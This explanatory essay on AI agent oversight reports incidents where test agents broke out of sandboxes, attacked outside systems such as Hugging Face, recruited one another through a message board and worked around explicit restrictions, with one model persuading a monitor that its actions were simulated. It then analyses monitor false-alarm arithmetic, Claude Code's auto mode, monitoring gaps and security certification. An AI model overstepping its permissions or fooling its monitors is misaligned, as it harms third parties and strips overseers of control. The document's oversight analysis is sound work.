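There are also reasons not to attribute the incidents entirely to the models' character. The testers had told the models to attack computers, removed the usual filters and sometimes given them tasks with no solution. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its commercial products cut the agents' tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. A developer can add these measures without retraining the model. The result doesn't prove that clear instructions are enough, because the ExploitGym agents were clearly told to use only the named weakness and put enormous effort into getting round that restriction.

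If the hazard was how the models behaved, securing laboratories protects the public only while a model is inside one. A company that buys a coding agent can't isolate it, because the agent needs passwords and often internet access to do its job. The buyer needs evidence of how the agent behaves when a task is impossible, the instructions are vague or a barrier turns out to be missing, but developers can't yet supply much of it. Anthropic says that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and that it had never tried a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

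The incidents happened only because both isolation and model conduct failed. Isolation should come first, because engineers know how to test it and it works even on models that nobody understands. A model's conduct should then determine how much access it gets outside the sandbox. Based on these incidents, Mythos 5 should get less access than Opus 4.7, which at least responded to signs that it lacked permission.

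### How often agents do this

Case reports can show that something is possible, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens. The calculated rate depends heavily on the denominator. In the UK AISI's test, 10 of 122 runs went wrong, or about one in 12. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs among roughly 141,000 transcripts, or one in about 23,500. All four incidents involved seven runs among the 481 million transcripts in the wider search, or one in about 69 million.

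The useful figure would be the share of runs that went wrong among those where the agent had a way out and a reason to take it, but nobody has published it. Most of the 481 million transcripts come from settings where Claude probably couldn't have attacked anyone, so the rate across them looks reassuringly small. The rate looks large in the UK AISI's 122 runs because they combined open internet access, missing filters and some unsolvable tasks.

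The runs weren't independent either, so the simple formulas for estimating failure rates don't apply. Some of the institute's agents picked up accounts and instructions that earlier ones had left behind. At OpenAI, the 700 agents recruited one another through a single message board. Counting them as 700 separate decisions to attack Hugging Face would be misleading, since most might have kept to their tasks if the first few hadn't found a way to leave notes.

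All of these figures include only the cases that were discovered. One agent's use of an anonymity network alerted the UK AISI, which found the other runs only when it went back through the transcripts. OpenAI found out only through an unrelated alert and a victim's announcement. Anthropic's first search missed an incident that was already six months old. The UK AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time.

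Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, because nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That reasoning is sensible, but a test of hacking agents can't confirm how agents behave on ordinary tasks such as sorting invoices. The UK AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, but says it can't yet tell how likely such activity is there.

Repeated simulations under fixed conditions at least let evaluators compare models. In September, the UK AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorization more often than the company's earlier models had.

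## Whether monitoring can pick out rare misbehaviour

OpenAI had transcripts of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it didn't detect the attack while it was happening. A company that runs many agents collects far more records than its staff can read, so it needs software to pick out the few that a person should read. Intrusion detection researchers have worked on this problem since about 1980, and their main difficulty is arithmetical and applies to AI agents too.

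### Known signs and unusual behaviour

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, describes two strategies from the field's early years. Signature detection looks for behaviour listed in advance as undesirable, such as a command from a known attack. Anomaly detection flags behaviour that is unusual for a particular user or computer.

Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) set out the classic form of anomaly detection. Denning hypothesised that people who break into a system, or abuse their access to it, will use it in abnormal ways. Her model builds a statistical profile of each user from the activity log, including how often they log in and how many files they open. It raises an alarm when new activity departs too far from the profile, so nobody has to know in advance how an attack works. The simplest version compares a count with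 a fixed limit, and another compares it with the user's own average and normal variation.

The payroll company's coding agent repairs software with an engineer's credentials. A signature detector would search its log for commands that delete a database table, passwords in outgoing messages, or connections to an anonymity network. (The UK AISI's July alert came from a sign of this last kind.) An anomaly detector would learn that the agent usually opens about 20 files and finishes within ten minutes, then flag a run that opened 3,000 files or continued all night.

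A signature detector misses anything that nobody thought to list. OpenAI's agents began by leaving a note asking for a missing file, and such a note is unlikely to appear on any list of known attacks. An anomaly detector might have flagged it because agents didn't normally leave notes. However, Axelsson points out that an attacker can gradually train such a detector to treat his activity as normal. An agent's normal behaviour also changes whenever its developer updates the model or an engineer gives it a new kind of work. If an agent has taken a forbidden shortcut since its first day, the detector's profile of normal behaviour will include that shortcut.

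AI developers now also use language models as monitors, which read an agent's record and judge it against written instructions. As in signature detection, somebody has to write down what is forbidden, but the monitor may recognise a forbidden act in a form that the writer didn't anticipate.

### Why most alarms are false

Axelsson's result applies to any of these methods. Let p be the base rate, the share of runs that are harmful. Let d be the detection rate, the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags, and let f be the false alarm rate, the share of harmless runs that it flags.

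Out of N runs, Np are harmful, and the monitor flags Npd of them. The other N(1 − p) are harmless, and it flags N(1 − p)f of those. Dividing the real alarms by all the alarms, N cancels out:

share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Anthropic's first search found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts. If each incident is counted as one transcript, a hypothetical monitor with a detection rate of 99 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would almost certainly flag all three. It would also flag about 1,410 of the others, so only about 3 of some 1,413 alarms, or 0.2 per cent, would be real.

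People tend to find this surprising because they think about the test's accuracy and forget how rare its target is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

A better detection rate would hardly help. Even if the monitor caught every harmful run, the share of real alarms would still be 0.2 per cent. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate f would have to fall to about 0.002 per cent, or one false alarm in about 47,000 harmless runs.

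Axelsson considered a small office network with a million log entries and two intrusions a day. Each intrusion leaves ten entries, so he treated the day's log as 100,000 events, two of them harmful. With a detection rate of 70 per cent and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, about 58 per cent of alarms would be real. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless events, the office would get 100 false alarms a day, and at best 2 per cent of its alarms would be real.

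He then compared this standard with published tests of detectors. Several detectors had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, though the best came close to meeting it. He had assumed the number of intrusions. He also thought proving that detectors could never meet the standard would take as much work as proving they could.

The result matters because somebody has to respond to the alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These studies suggested that most people would stop trusting a device long before half of its alarms were false. He also mentions an old rule that burglars should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

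A monitor can be useful even when most of its alarms are false. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, one person could check 1,413 of them in about three weeks, and many companies would pay for that to find three break-ins. But the same false alarm rate across the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's wider search would produce 4.8 million false alarms. Checking those would take about 400,000 hours, or 200 people working for a year.

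False alarms can also be informative. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) argues that researchers should analyse them as closely as real detections. If half of the payroll company's false alarms came from one nightly backup, an engineer could remove them with a single rule.

### Anomaly detection outside the laboratory

By 2010 researchers had published a great deal on detecting anomalies with machine learning, but few organisations used it to protect real networks. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World* (2010).

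"Outside the Closed World", a 2010 paper by Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, argues that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding something new. A shop's recommendation system has millions of past purchases to learn from, but an intrusion detector has plenty of examples of normal traffic and few or none of the attack it needs to find. Mistakes also do more harm in intrusion detection. A customer can ignore a bad book recommendation, whereas a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage.

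Normal network traffic also varies far more than people expect, so unusual events are common and mostly harmless. Sommer and Paxson describe a "semantic gap" between an alarm and its meaning. A detector can report that a computer sent ten times as much data as usual, but the analyst needs to know whether that was a theft or a backup. Detectors were also hard to evaluate, because companies rarely share real traffic and researchers kept using old, artificial datasets. A detector could do well on those datasets and still fail on a working network.

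Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to choose a narrow target, understand why a detector works, and study its mistakes on real traffic. They did not conclude that machine learning was useless for security.

Most of these difficulties carry over to AI agents. The payroll company's agent will open far more salary records than usual at the end of the tax year, and an anomaly detector can't distinguish this legitimate work from misuse. A language model used as a monitor narrows the semantic gap, since it can read the engineer's request and explain in words why it raised an alarm. But the explanation may be wrong, so somebody still has to check it.

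### Adding a second check

The usual reply to Axelsson's result is to check the flagged runs again. Suppose a second monitor examines the 1,413 alarms with the same error rates as the first, and its mistakes are independent of the first's. It would wrongly confirm 1 per cent of the 1,410 false alarms, or about 14, and would almost certainly keep the three real ones. An analyst could read the remaining 17 or so alarms in an afternoon, and about 17 per cent of them would be real.

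The gain from adding a second monitor depends on how independent its mistakes are of the first monitor's. If it makes the same mistakes, it confirms all 1,410 false alarms, and the share of alarms that are real stays at 0.2 per cent. Even if the monitors share only a tenth of their false alarms and are otherwise independent, about 154 false alarms remain.

| Arrangement | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
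|---|---|---|---|
| One check, 1 per cent false alarm rate | 3 | 1,410 | 0.2 per cent |
| One check, 0.002 per cent false alarm rate | 3 | 3 | 50 per cent |
| Two independent checks | 3 | 14 | 17 per cent |
| Two checks that share a tenth of their false alarms | 3 | 154 | 2 per cent |
| Two checks that make the same mistakes | 3 | 1,410 | 0.2 per cent |

Two monitors are likely to make the same mistakes when they read the same log. For example, if an engineer asks the agent to test the company's defences, the log will be full of commands that look suspicious, and both monitors may wrongly flag them.

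Requiring two monitors to agree also means that a real case is missed if either monitor fails to flag it. If each monitor independently catches 99 per cent of harmful runs, both will flag about 98 per cent. A company could instead investigate whenever either monitor raised an alarm, but it would then get roughly twice as many false alarms as with one monitor.

Another response is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. The company might investigate a run by the coding agent only after several alarms. This would help if harmless runs set off alarms at random, but much less with the agent that is testing the company's defences, because its run would keep setting them off.

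### A two-stage monitor in use

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a monitor that checks the agent's actions before they take effect. Anthropic introduced this "auto mode" after its agents misread what users wanted. One deleted branches of a code repository, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

According to the notes site samsen-knowledge, the first stage gives a quick yes or no, and the second reasons about an action only if the first flags it. gu-log (2026) reports Anthropic's own test results for each arrangement.

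| Test | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by agents | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5 per cent | 0.4 per cent |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Harmful actions missed | 6.6 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Harmful actions missed | 1.8 per cent | 5.7 per cent |

The second stage removed about 95 per cent of the false alarms, but it also dismissed about one in nine of the overreaching actions that the first stage had caught. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent.

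A false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent per action is still high by Axelsson's standard. If one action in 10,000 were harmful, only about 2 per cent of blocks would be justified. In a run of 200 harmless actions, the chance of at least one wrongful block would be about 55 per cent if false alarms occur independently.

Auto mode can tolerate this because an analyst doesn't have to investigate each block. The agent receives the reason and can try something else, and the system asks the user only after three blocks in a row. Where a blocked action is easy to replace, automatic blocking therefore avoids much of Axelsson's problem. It is less suitable where a mistaken block could itself do harm, such as stopping a payroll run on payday.

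A harder test gave much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an experiment with 253 actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks, where permitted and forbidden targets were close together. The monitor missed 81 per cent of the forbidden actions and blocked 19.8 per cent of the permitted ones. According to the article, this does not contradict Anthropic's 17 per cent, which came from real cases rather than from tasks built to probe the boundary.

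Even so, 27 of the monitor's 49 blocks were correct, or 55 per cent. That is far higher than 2 per cent, even though this monitor performed much worse, because more than half of the actions in the experiment were forbidden. When forbidden actions are that common, even a poor monitor's blocks are often correct. A company that sees a high share of correct alarms in a vendor's test should therefore ask how many harmful cases the vendor included.

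### People as the second check

The traditional alternative to auto mode is to ask the user to approve each action. Anthropic compared the two, and Hyrax reports that human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent), while the monitor stopped 937 (89 per cent).

The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from roughly 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests for approval. The monitor's rate did not change with session length, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of these requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code shows them, so they seem to pay more attention when they have one substantial thing to judge.

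This fits Axelsson's guess about operators who stop believing alarms. Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells the product, but anyone who has clicked through a series of warnings would expect the decline over a session. Simon Willison, a software developer, agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval, but points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got through. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidents.

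The email assistant's "approve" button has the same weakness. It protects an owner who sends five messages a day much better than one who sends two hundred.

### Monitors that accept the agent's excuse

Anthropic also replayed its 2026 incidents through a monitor that reviews records after the event. This monitor runs on Claude Opus 4.8, with a second stage to filter out false alarms. It flagged only about 1 per cent of Claude Mythos 5's actions, because it treated Mythos 5's written claim that everything was a simulation as true. When the researchers removed the written reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

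The monitor was meant to check Mythos 5's judgement, but it shared the agent's error because it accepted the mistaken conclusion along with the rest of the record. A second monitor that read the same reasoning might well have made the same error. Claude Code's auto mode avoids this problem by hiding the agent's reasoning from its monitor.

Hiding a model's reasoning from the monitor doesn't always help. The internal research model that broke into outsiders' accounts eventually wrote about the harm it had done, and the monitor would have flagged the incident because of this. When given only the actions, the monitor flagged nothing. Auto mode, which checks only the actions, would have blocked 7 per cent of them, because the exercise looked too much like a legitimate hacking contest. The corresponding figures were 66 per cent for Mythos 5 and 55 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7.

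Using one monitor that has access to the reasoning and one that doesn't would therefore be more useful than using two copies of either. The company would have to investigate whenever either monitor raised an alarm and accept the extra false alarms, because requiring both to agree would have missed both the Mythos 5 case and the internal model's case.

Replaying known incidents can measure whether a monitor detects them, but not how often it raises false alarms. Anthropic's filters against hacking requests would have stopped all three incidents it replayed, within the first few thousand words. They would also have stopped every legitimate run of the same tests, because the test instructions describe an attack. Anthropic has since built monitors that block attempts to leave a sandbox, and says they reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents.

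A capable model may also learn to evade a monitor, so good results on past incidents don't guarantee good results on future ones.

### Activity that no monitor sees

The detection rate in Axelsson's formula assumes that the monitor examines every run. If it flags 99 per cent of the harmful runs it examines but examines only half of all harmful runs, the true detection rate is about 50 per cent.

In the summer of 2026, roughly half of the text from Anthropic's agent software passed through the main monitor at some point, according to an account of the company's August risk report (ai.rud.is, 2026). The second stage sent about 50 runs a week to researchers for manual review, few enough that a researcher could find a single case of real misbehaviour among them. Anthropic also acknowledged in the report that there were simple ways to disable the monitoring, and left the details out of the public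 version. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that the company had extended this kind of monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents.

Reviews after the event can also come too late. The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar.

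A configuration setting caused the largest known gap in monitoring. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the setting switched off the filter for conversations in which contractors rated Claude's answers. It also switched off the filter's log entries, so for almost a year there were no alarms to investigate, real or false. Anthropic later had a model scan the stored conversations, and people read 62 that it had marked as high-risk. They found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help.

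Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased the danger to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it says the discovery makes it more likely that similar problems exist elsewhere, and it has raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low".

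## Whether certificates track security

Anthropic could examine the gap in its monitoring because it had stored the conversations. A hospital or payroll company that buys an AI product can't read the seller's logs, and it rarely has the staff to test the product properly. The buyer may instead ask for a certificate, an outside body's statement that a product or its maker meets a standard.

A certificate tracks security if certified products are harder to attack, or less harmful, than similar uncertified products. Several security certification schemes are old enough for people to have checked this.

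### Few takers for the highest classes

The National Computer Security Center expected vendors to move up the Orange Book's classes by getting their existing products rated C2, adding sensitivity labels to reach B1, and then starting on systems for B2 to A1, which the center considered the interesting work. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) shows that few got that far. The center completed 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, and 60 of them were at C2 or B1. Only 15 were at B2 or above, and some of those were for new versions of the same product.

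Major vendors stopped seeking high-security evaluations mainly because they had too few customers. Digital Equipment cancelled the last such evaluation in 1990 for this reason. Commercial customers also had no use for the rules on security labels, which were awkward in practice. A Naval Research Laboratory experiment found that a military message system built on these rules was almost unusable.

Vendors who did apply found the results hard to predict. A 1982 draft named products that ought to qualify for each class, including IBM's RACF, a security add-on for mainframes, for C2. The final version left out the examples, and in 1984 the examiners rated RACF C1. People at the time attributed the rating to RACF's lack of a safeguard against new files containing data from deleted ones.

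Later disputes were less clear-cut. The C2 rules covered "named objects" such as files, but vendors and examiners argued over whether the term included the channels programs use to communicate. One entry on the center's discussion forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

The Orange Book required little design documentation at C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s examiners were demanding much more, because they couldn't otherwise understand the systems. Vendors hired people to write documents that satisfied the examiners but didn't guide the programmers, so the documents added to the cost without improving the product.

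The government then set a lower target. Under a 1987 policy with the slogan "C2 by '92", agencies that handled national security information had to use C2 systems. The number of evaluations rose to 17 in 1994. But in the late 1990s, independent researchers began to publish flaws in commercial products, and evaluated products did no better under attack than unevaluated ones.

Lipner gives no figures for that comparison, but officials came to a similar view. In 2014 the US Common Criteria scheme, the center's successor, stated that broad evaluations of operating systems didn't improve security enough to justify their cost, and that it would test only specific features. A panellist quoted in the National Academies' *Summary of a Workshop on Software Certification and Dependability* (2004) had already said of C2 ratings that "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't".

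Lipner credits the Orange Book with making vendors more aware of security. Most major vendors sought a C2 rating, and the features C2 required are now common, though vendors might have added them anyway. He thinks the book's negatives outweigh its positives. He reviewed drafts of the book and later ran Microsoft's secure development programme, so he knew both sides, but he tells much of the story from the vendors' point of view.

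### The vendor picks the laboratory

A 1970 report by a Defense Science Board task force, chaired by Willis Ware, recommended that experts acting for the official responsible for a system examine it. The National Security Agency examined systems under the Orange Book, but under the Common Criteria the vendor chooses and pays a commercial laboratory to do so.

Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, point out that a vendor will prefer a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. To guard against this, the scheme has a government body read the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate, and that body can withdraw the licence of a laboratory that does poor work. But Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, and stricter laboratories complained of losing business.

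The Ingenico i3300 is a payment terminal into which shoppers in the UK put their bank card and type their PIN. Its makers advertised it as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. Such terminals are required to detect or defeat any device added to record PINs. Researchers showed that a criminal could get round this by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto a wire that carried unencrypted PINs and card details. The recording device would fit in a compartment at the back of the terminal. Criminals were already carrying out similar attacks before the researchers published theirs.

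The researchers asked which laboratory had examined the terminal but couldn't find out, and they were refused a copy of the report. If the terminal had held a genuine Common Criteria certificate, both would have been public. It turned out that a licensed laboratory had done the work but no government body had reviewed it. The UK banks' trade association ran its own version of the scheme and used a label few shopkeepers would distinguish from the official one, calling the terminals "evaluated" rather than "certified".

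The terminal never went through the full Common Criteria process, so the case is weak evidence against that process. It is better evidence of how reliable a laboratory's approval is when nobody checks the laboratory.

### What the examiners left out

A vendor can also get an accurate certificate that covers only part of a product. Banks keep their most important cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, which are small tamper-resistant computers. One such module, the IBM 4758, had the highest grade under FIPS 140, a US government standard for such equipment. Layers of tamper-detecting mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors protected it against being opened. The evaluation didn't cover the IBM software that banks ran on the module, and that software had a flaw.

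The software was supposed to stop any single person from learning a key. A strong key had 112 bits, in two 56-bit halves. For compatibility with older equipment, the module also accepted 56-bit keys, which an attacker in 2001 could find in two days by trying every possibility. The software therefore refused to export a strong key protected by a weak one.

However, it didn't check that the two halves of a strong key belonged together. An attacker with access to the module could have it generate two weak keys, find each by trial and error, and join them into one strong key that he knew. He could then export the bank's keys under that key and decrypt them. Finding two 56-bit keys separately takes at most 2⁵⁷ guesses, while finding a 112-bit key all at once could take 2¹¹², about 36 million billion times as many.

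The certificate was accurate about the hardware, but a bank buys a module to keep its keys secret, and that depends on both the hardware and the software. Murdoch and colleagues say there is still no general technique for determining whether a system is secure when only some of its parts have been certified. AI products have the same problem, as the email assistant's calendar leak showed.

Ware proposed separate certificates for the design, for each installation and for later changes. A design certificate would establish that the safeguards work. An installation certificate would establish that a particular organisation had set them up properly and had suitable procedures in place. Recertification would follow periodically, as circumstances required. Certificates issued under the Orange Book, FIPS 140 and the Common Criteria are all design certificates.

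Payment terminals show why the last of Ware's proposals matters. Their certificates expire, but probably only after the vendor has stopped selling that terminal model. Murdoch and colleagues suggest repeating the examination whenever criminals learn a new technique.

Their last complaint is that certificates can be used against people who never chose the product. When a customer disputes a withdrawal, the bank may use a certificate as evidence that the customer was careless or dishonest, while keeping the report behind it secret. The customer's expert then can't learn what the examiners left out.

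### When the wrong firms want the seal

A certificate can also mislead because of who applies for it, a problem economists call adverse selection. For example, bad drivers have more reason than good ones to want generous car insurance, so an insurer that can't tell them apart attracts a disproportionate share of bad drivers.

*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether certificates track security using privacy seals, the badges that websites display to reassure visitors. It rated about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited each site, gave it a fresh email address and installed any programs it offered. Sites received bad ratings for behaviour such as sending a flood of junk mail or installing spyware. Edelman discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

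| Seal | Untrustworthy among certified sites | Untrustworthy among other sites |
|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 50 of 924 (5.4 per cent) | 2.5 per cent |
| BBBOnLine | 3 of 287 (1.0 per cent) | 2.5 per cent |

A site with a TRUSTe seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without one. One certified site offered "free" gifts, and a test address given to it received 485 emails a week.

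Let t mean that a site is trustworthy and s that it has the seal. By Bayes' rule, a visitor who sees the seal should revise P(t), her estimate that the site is trustworthy, to

P(t given s) = P(s given t) × P(t) / P(s)

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a site is trustworthy given that it has a seal, P(t given s), is higher than P(t) only if P(s given t) is higher than P(s). Since P(s) is an average over trustworthy and untrustworthy sites, that happens only if trustworthy sites have the seal more often than untrustworthy ones do. In Edelman's data, 0.17 per cent of trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38 per cent of untrustworthy sites, so a well-informed visitor should have trusted a site less after seeing the seal.

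Complicated sites might both want a seal and have more ways to fail an automated test. Edelman therefore repeated the analysis using only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, and the TRUSTe result was smaller but still statistically significant. Certified sites also got worse over time. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 members in January 2006 were. (He applied his current ratings to past members, so this trend is rough.)

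TRUSTe earned a fee for each site it certified and nothing for those it refused. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. It had also received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding, saying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's result, because a site can improve its privacy policy to get a seal and still send more junk mail than an ordinary site that never applied. TRUSTe's rules also didn't forbid everything SiteAdvisor counted against a site, so part of the gap comes from visitors expecting more of the seal than it covered.

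BBBOnLine did better, probably because it was stricter. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record on complaints, and staff evaluated them in detail. But three bad sites are too few to establish that certified sites differed from uncertified ones. The scrutiny was also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates, and it later closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

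### Cyber Essentials

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme has the most encouraging record. It started in 2014 and covers five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, access control, malware protection, and prompt updates. An organisation can answer a questionnaire that an outside assessor verifies, or pay for Cyber Essentials Plus, which adds tests of the organisation's systems. Certificates last one year.

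*Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, examined whether the five protections work. They picked 200 published vulnerabilities at random and compared them with the equipment and habits of four small firms, including a web developer and a hotel business. At least one firm was exposed to 137 of the vulnerabilities. The protections would fully block 95 of those 137 (69 per cent) and partly block 40. Blocking most of the 40 depended on a software vendor releasing an update. The remaining two of the 137 were in products that nobody could repair.

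The study worked out on paper, without attacking the firms, what would happen if each one followed the rules almost perfectly. It covered only remote attacks with readily available tools, leaving out dishonest employees, deceptive emails and attackers who pick a particular victim. The results support the list of protections but don't show that certified firms follow it.

Pye Tait Consulting's government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) reports that an earlier study led by Such found 99 per cent of vulnerabilities mitigated. The later paper's figure is close to that only if partly blocked vulnerabilities are included.

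Insurance claims come closer to measuring what happens to certified firms. Data from 2022 suggested that certified firms made 80 per cent fewer claims than uncertified organisations with the same policy. More recently, the National Cyber Security Centre put the difference at 92 per cent, using data from the company that provides the insurance bundled with the certificate. A UK government press release cites this figure as "proving it works".

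The 92 per cent difference doesn't quite prove that certification prevents attacks, because organisations choose whether to apply. Most certified organisations told Pye Tait that they would probably have adopted the protections anyway, and the consultants suggest that these organisations may have been more careful from the start. If so, some of the difference comes from selection, which makes the certificate look more effective than it is. The certificate may still help insurers and customers identify careful firms. But selection matters to a government that wants to reduce the number of attacks, because making careless firms apply might achieve much less than a 92 per cent reduction.

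Other evidence is mixed. Only 8 per cent of organisations using the scheme to manage their suppliers had noticed fewer incidents, while 35 per cent had not and 57 per cent couldn't tell. *Mind the security gap* starts from the fact that attackers have compromised prominent UK organisations that held the certificate at the time. The Record reported on the scheme's tenth anniversary that just over 31,000 organisations were certified, fewer than 1 per cent of those eligible.

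Still, Cyber Essentials avoids some of the older schemes' problems. It is aimed at common attacks and does not guarantee protection against determined ones. Its rules are specific enough to check, such as the requirement to install security updates within 14 days. The certificate usually covers the whole organisation, which has to renew it every year.

### What AI certificates cover

Certification for AI is more varied. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers an organisation's management system for AI, meaning its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and ways of correcting mistakes. An auditor might check that the company behind the email assistant has a procedure for assessing new models and follows it, but doesn't have to test how the assistant responds to a newsletter containing hostile instructions.

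HITRUST, a US organisation best known for certifying how healthcare companies protect data, also certifies the security of AI systems. An outside assessor tests whether the company has put a list of controls in place, much as in Cyber Essentials Plus. The assessor could establish that only two engineers can change an AI assistant's instructions, but that wouldn't show how often the assistant follows instructions from unauthorised people.

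*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes that independent experts audit the developers of the most capable models. The auditors would examine the whole organisation, with deep and secure access to information that the company doesn't publish. The paper sets out AI Assurance Levels, which run from audits of limited duration to continuous verification that should hold up even if someone tries to deceive the auditor. Like the Common Criteria's levels, they grade how much confidence an audit justifies. The paper also discusses the risks of having the audited company pay for the audit, and the alternatives.

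Defence and national security bodies can ask for an assurance case, a written argument that a particular system is acceptable for a particular use, with evidence for every step. Suppose a ministry wants to use the email assistant. The main claim might be that the assistant won't send classified material outside the ministry. The supporting claims would be that the ministry's software blocks outside addresses, that testers failed to get round the block, and that only two named administrators can change it. A reviewer can challenge each step separately.

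This format meets Khlaaf's demand that any safety claim specify the setting. But the people who write the case usually want approval, and can build a persuasive argument from favourable evidence. The ministry therefore needs a reviewer who is rewarded for finding flaws in the case.

| Approach | What someone examines | Who examines it | How long the result holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's procedures for managing AI | A certification body that the company hires | Normally three years, with yearly checks |
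| HITRUST's AI certificate | Security controls around an AI system | An outside assessor, with HITRUST reviewing the work | One or two years |
| AI Assurance Levels | The developer's systems, practices and safety claims | Independent auditors with access to private information | From a single period to continuously, depending on the level |
| Assurance case | The argument and evidence for one use in one setting | The buyer or an independent reviewer | Until an assumption or a piece of evidence fails |

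### A new model in April

Suppose the email assistant's company earns all of these certificates on 1 March. As part of the work, testers send the assistant 3,000 hostile newsletters chosen at random from a large collection, and it never tries to send out a bank statement. By the rule of three, the failure rate for newsletters of that kind is below about 0.1 per cent.

On 1 April, the developer of the underlying model replaces it with a new version. The new model writes better replies, but it follows the instructions in one of every 200 hostile newsletters. If a fraudster sends 10,000 of them, the assistant will try to send out about 50 bank statements. The March result implied at most about 10.

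The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate remains valid because the company's procedures haven't changed. If those procedures are good, they require a new risk assessment in April, but an auditor may not check until the following March whether anyone did it.

Most of the evidence for the HITRUST certificate also remains valid. The same two engineers control the instructions, the logs still work, and outgoing mail is still held until an owner clicks "approve". If owners read what they approve, they will stop most of the 50 statements. Any filter the company adjusted to the old model needs retesting.

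When the model changes, an engineer can immediately identify the step in the assurance case that depends on the 3,000 newsletters. She has to repeat that test but can keep the steps about ordinary software. She can do this only if somebody tells her about the change, so the company's contract should require notice.

A one-off audit under *Frontier AI Auditing* would describe only the March model. Continuous verification could catch the April change, but it costs more and requires the company to give outsiders permanent access.

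If the developer updates the model every month, an annual test of its behaviour describes the version in use for only one month of the year. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate remains accurate longest because it depends least on the model's behaviour. A buyer who sees a certificate with a distant expiry date should therefore ask whether anyone tested the model. A test of behaviour is more informative, but a certificate based on one should name the version tested and lapse when the developer replaces it.

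### Audits under Illinois law

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), it is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of AI developers' safety practices. The audits start in 2028 and apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, probably only a handful of developers. The email assistant's company would be exempt unless it also trained a model of that size.

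Each developer has to publish a safety framework, and the auditor checks whether the developer complies with it. A developer with modest commitments would pass more easily, as a vendor with a modest security target does under the Common Criteria.

Illinois limits this freedom by listing what the framework must cover. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), the requirements include thresholds for catastrophic risk, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company could evade human oversight. The developer still sets the thresholds, and it must explain how it decides that a model has changed enough to need another review. In the April example, the developer's own rule would therefore determine whether anyone reviewed the new version before the next audit.

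Here too, the developer hires the auditor, which recreates the conflict of interest that Murdoch and colleagues found in security laboratories. But the state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the audit reports, and the public gets a redacted summary. From 2027, the law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. The attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation, which is 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered and far less for the largest.

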